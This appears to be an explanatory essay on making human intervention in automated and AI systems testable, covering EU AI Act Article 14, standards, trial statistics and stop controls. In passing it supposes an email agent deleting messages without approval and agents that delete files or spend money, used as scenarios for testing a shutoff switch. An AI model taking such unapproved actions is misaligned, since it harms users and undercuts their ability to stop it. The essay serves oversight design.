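*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition of the current text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

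These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of electricity supply. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

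Article 14 will still not cover many of the machines that have shown why intervention matters. Cars, aircraft and trains come under separate laws, and the EU is to add the Act's requirements to those laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

Article 14 contains no time limit and no minimum success rate. Read alone, its clause on stopping requires only that a stop exist and lead to a safe state. But the article also requires "effective" oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks, in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. A regulator could reasonably argue that a stop button is not effective if the harm is always done before anyone can press it. A provider could reply that the law requires only what is appropriate and proportionate, and that a faster stop was not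 feasible. The regulator's reading fits the article's purpose better, but companies cannot tell from the text how fast a stop must be.

A European standard may make this more precise. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on human oversight from Germany's standards body, has clauses on the "reaction timeframe", on overload, and on cases where people cannot feasibly intervene in real time. The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026. A system that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published so far, on quality management.

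In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervision agency recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever the system's level of autonomy (AESIA, 2025). But stopping a system immediately can be unsafe. One of the guide's examples is an insulin pump. Switching off a faulty pump prevents an overdose, but someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. Switching it off is safe only if the patient has another supply, such as an injection pen, and knows how much to take.

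### A requirement that someone can test

A rule that an operator must be "able to intervene" is hard to enforce, because people can always dispute it afterwards. A testable version would specify what has to happen:

*For a named failure, a typical operator, warned only as they would be in service, must bring the system to a stated safe condition within the time available, in a stated share of trials.*

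Each part of the test rules out an easy way to pass. The operator must be typical, so the company can't use its best test pilot. Operators must get only the warnings they would get in service, so testers can't tell them to expect a failure. Testers must also reproduce any false alarms that the failure would cause, which Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out. The safe condition must be stated, so testers can't count a hand on the wheel as success if the car then leaves the road.

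In one example, a car steers itself on a motorway while the driver supervises. The test specifies that the automatic steering fails without warning as the car enters a bend with a radius of 750 metres at 100 km/h, so the car goes straight on. To pass, the driver must keep all four wheels on the paved surface and return to the lane. There are 3.35 metres between the side of the car and the edge of the hard shoulder.

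From the road's point of view, the car accelerates sideways at a = v²/r, which is about 1.03 metres per second squared. Suppose the driver responds after t seconds and steers hard enough to give the car a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. The car then drifts by at most

drift = at²/2 + (at)²/(2(4 − a))

The first term is the drift before the driver steers, and the second is the further drift until the steering stops it. The total drift reaches 3.35 metres when t is about 2.2 seconds, so the driver has that long to start steering. At 80 km/h, the driver would have about 2.9 seconds.

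The carmaker could now require that, when the steering fails in this way, drivers keep the car on the paved surface and return it to its lane in at least 90% of cases. These drivers would be ordinary buyers of the car who have used the system long enough to feel comfortable with it and do not expect a failure. For safety, the test should take place in a simulator or on a track with plenty of space beside the bend.

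The same form would suit an AI agent that manages email. The failure could be deleting messages without approval, and the safe condition could be that the agent has stopped with no more than 20 messages permanently lost. At ten deletions a second, the user would have two seconds to stop it. Hardly anyone could act that quickly, so the designers would have to slow the agent down or keep deleted messages recoverable.

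### How many trials the share demands

If 20 drivers all succeed, it is tempting to conclude that nearly every driver would. But if the true success rate were only 86%, 20 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 successes out of 20 therefore support a claim of only about 86%. In general, n successes without a failure support a success rate p for which

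pⁿ = 0.05

The guidance in ISO 26262 describes 20 successes in 20 trials as suitable evidence for class C2, which starts at 90% controllability, although it states that this result demonstrates only 85%. Supporting a stronger claim takes many more trials.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed if none fail | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

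The 29 trials for the car require 29 different drivers, because a driver who has experienced one failure will watch for the next. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, people took over about a second faster the second time, which would be nearly half of the 2.2 seconds available.

A small test can also reject a good design. If 99% of drivers could handle the failure, the car would have only a 75% chance of passing a test in which all 29 drivers must succeed. With 46 drivers and one failure allowed, the chance rises to 92%. The carmaker has to choose the number of drivers in advance, because a team that keeps adding drivers until the result looks good will eventually approve many bad designs.

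Suppose 41 of the 46 drivers succeed. Although that is 89%, close to the target, a sample of this size supports a claim of only about 78%. The carmaker could then add a warning, make the car slow down before bends, or switch to shared control, and test again with new drivers.

The result also applies only to people and conditions like those in the test. Half an hour in a simulator cannot reproduce the inattention that may follow a year of uneventful commuting, so even a careful test is more likely to overstate the success rate than to understate it. An average can also hide a group that often fails. If 90% of drivers succeed 95% of the time and the other 10% succeed half the time, the overall rate is still above 90%.

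### Failures that nobody has named

The main objection to such a requirement is that every test must specify a failure in advance, while Stensson and Jansson were most concerned about failures that nobody had predicted. A company could pass every test and still leave its operators unable to intervene when something untested goes wrong.

One partial answer is to specify effects instead of causes, as simulator exercises for a loss of power already do. Monkhouse's hazard analysis method builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts consider four ways a command can be unsafe. The system may fail to give it, give it when it should not, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Testing drivers on each covers many causes at once. The FLEX rule similarly starts from a loss of power and cooling.

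This works less well when effects combine, as they did for the MCAS and Forsmark crews, because testers can try only some of the combinations. Ten single effects make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and testing each set of three with 29 crews would take 3,480 trials.

Another answer is to keep the failure secret from the people in the test. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams reported testing 18 airline pilots in a simulator on emergencies such as a stall and an engine failure. The pilots responded promptly and much alike when the emergencies were presented as they are in training, but more slowly and with more variation when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A crew's success in a rehearsed drill is therefore weak evidence of how it would cope with a surprise.

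AESIA recommends something similar for AI systems. A "forced error" mode deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an unsuitable insulin dose, so that testers can see whether the doctor notices. The guide restricts the mode to test environments because a false dose could harm a real patient. This makes the test less realistic, since doctors who know they are being tested may check more carefully. Running such tests during ordinary training sessions, without announcing which cases are false, would reduce this problem.

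Testers can also keep the failures secret from the designers. If an outside team chooses the failures after the design is complete, the company cannot tailor its controls and warnings to them. The results then give some evidence about failures the designers did not have in mind, though only those the outside team could imagine.

The third answer is to provide general-purpose controls. A portable pump, an anchor that drops without electricity, and a switch that cuts off an agent's access to every account can each help with many different failures. Testers can try such a control in many situations without claiming to have listed them all. To test the switch, they could run agents that delete files, send messages or spend money, and see whether ordinary users can find it and stop the harm in time.

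However, general-purpose controls tend to be blunt. Cutting off an agent stops its useful work along with the harm, and dropping anchor may hold a ferry in the path of another ship. Operators who know these drawbacks may hesitate, so the tests should include realistic consequences for stopping. They should also include situations in which stopping would be the wrong decision, so that an operator can't get a perfect score by stopping the system at every odd noise.

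No number of trials can show how often operators would cope with failures that nobody involved has imagined. A company can get some evidence after release by recording every unexpected event in which someone tried to intervene, including the attempts that worked. If operators cope much less often in those events than they did in the tests, the company should stop relying on the test results and give operators more time or better controls.
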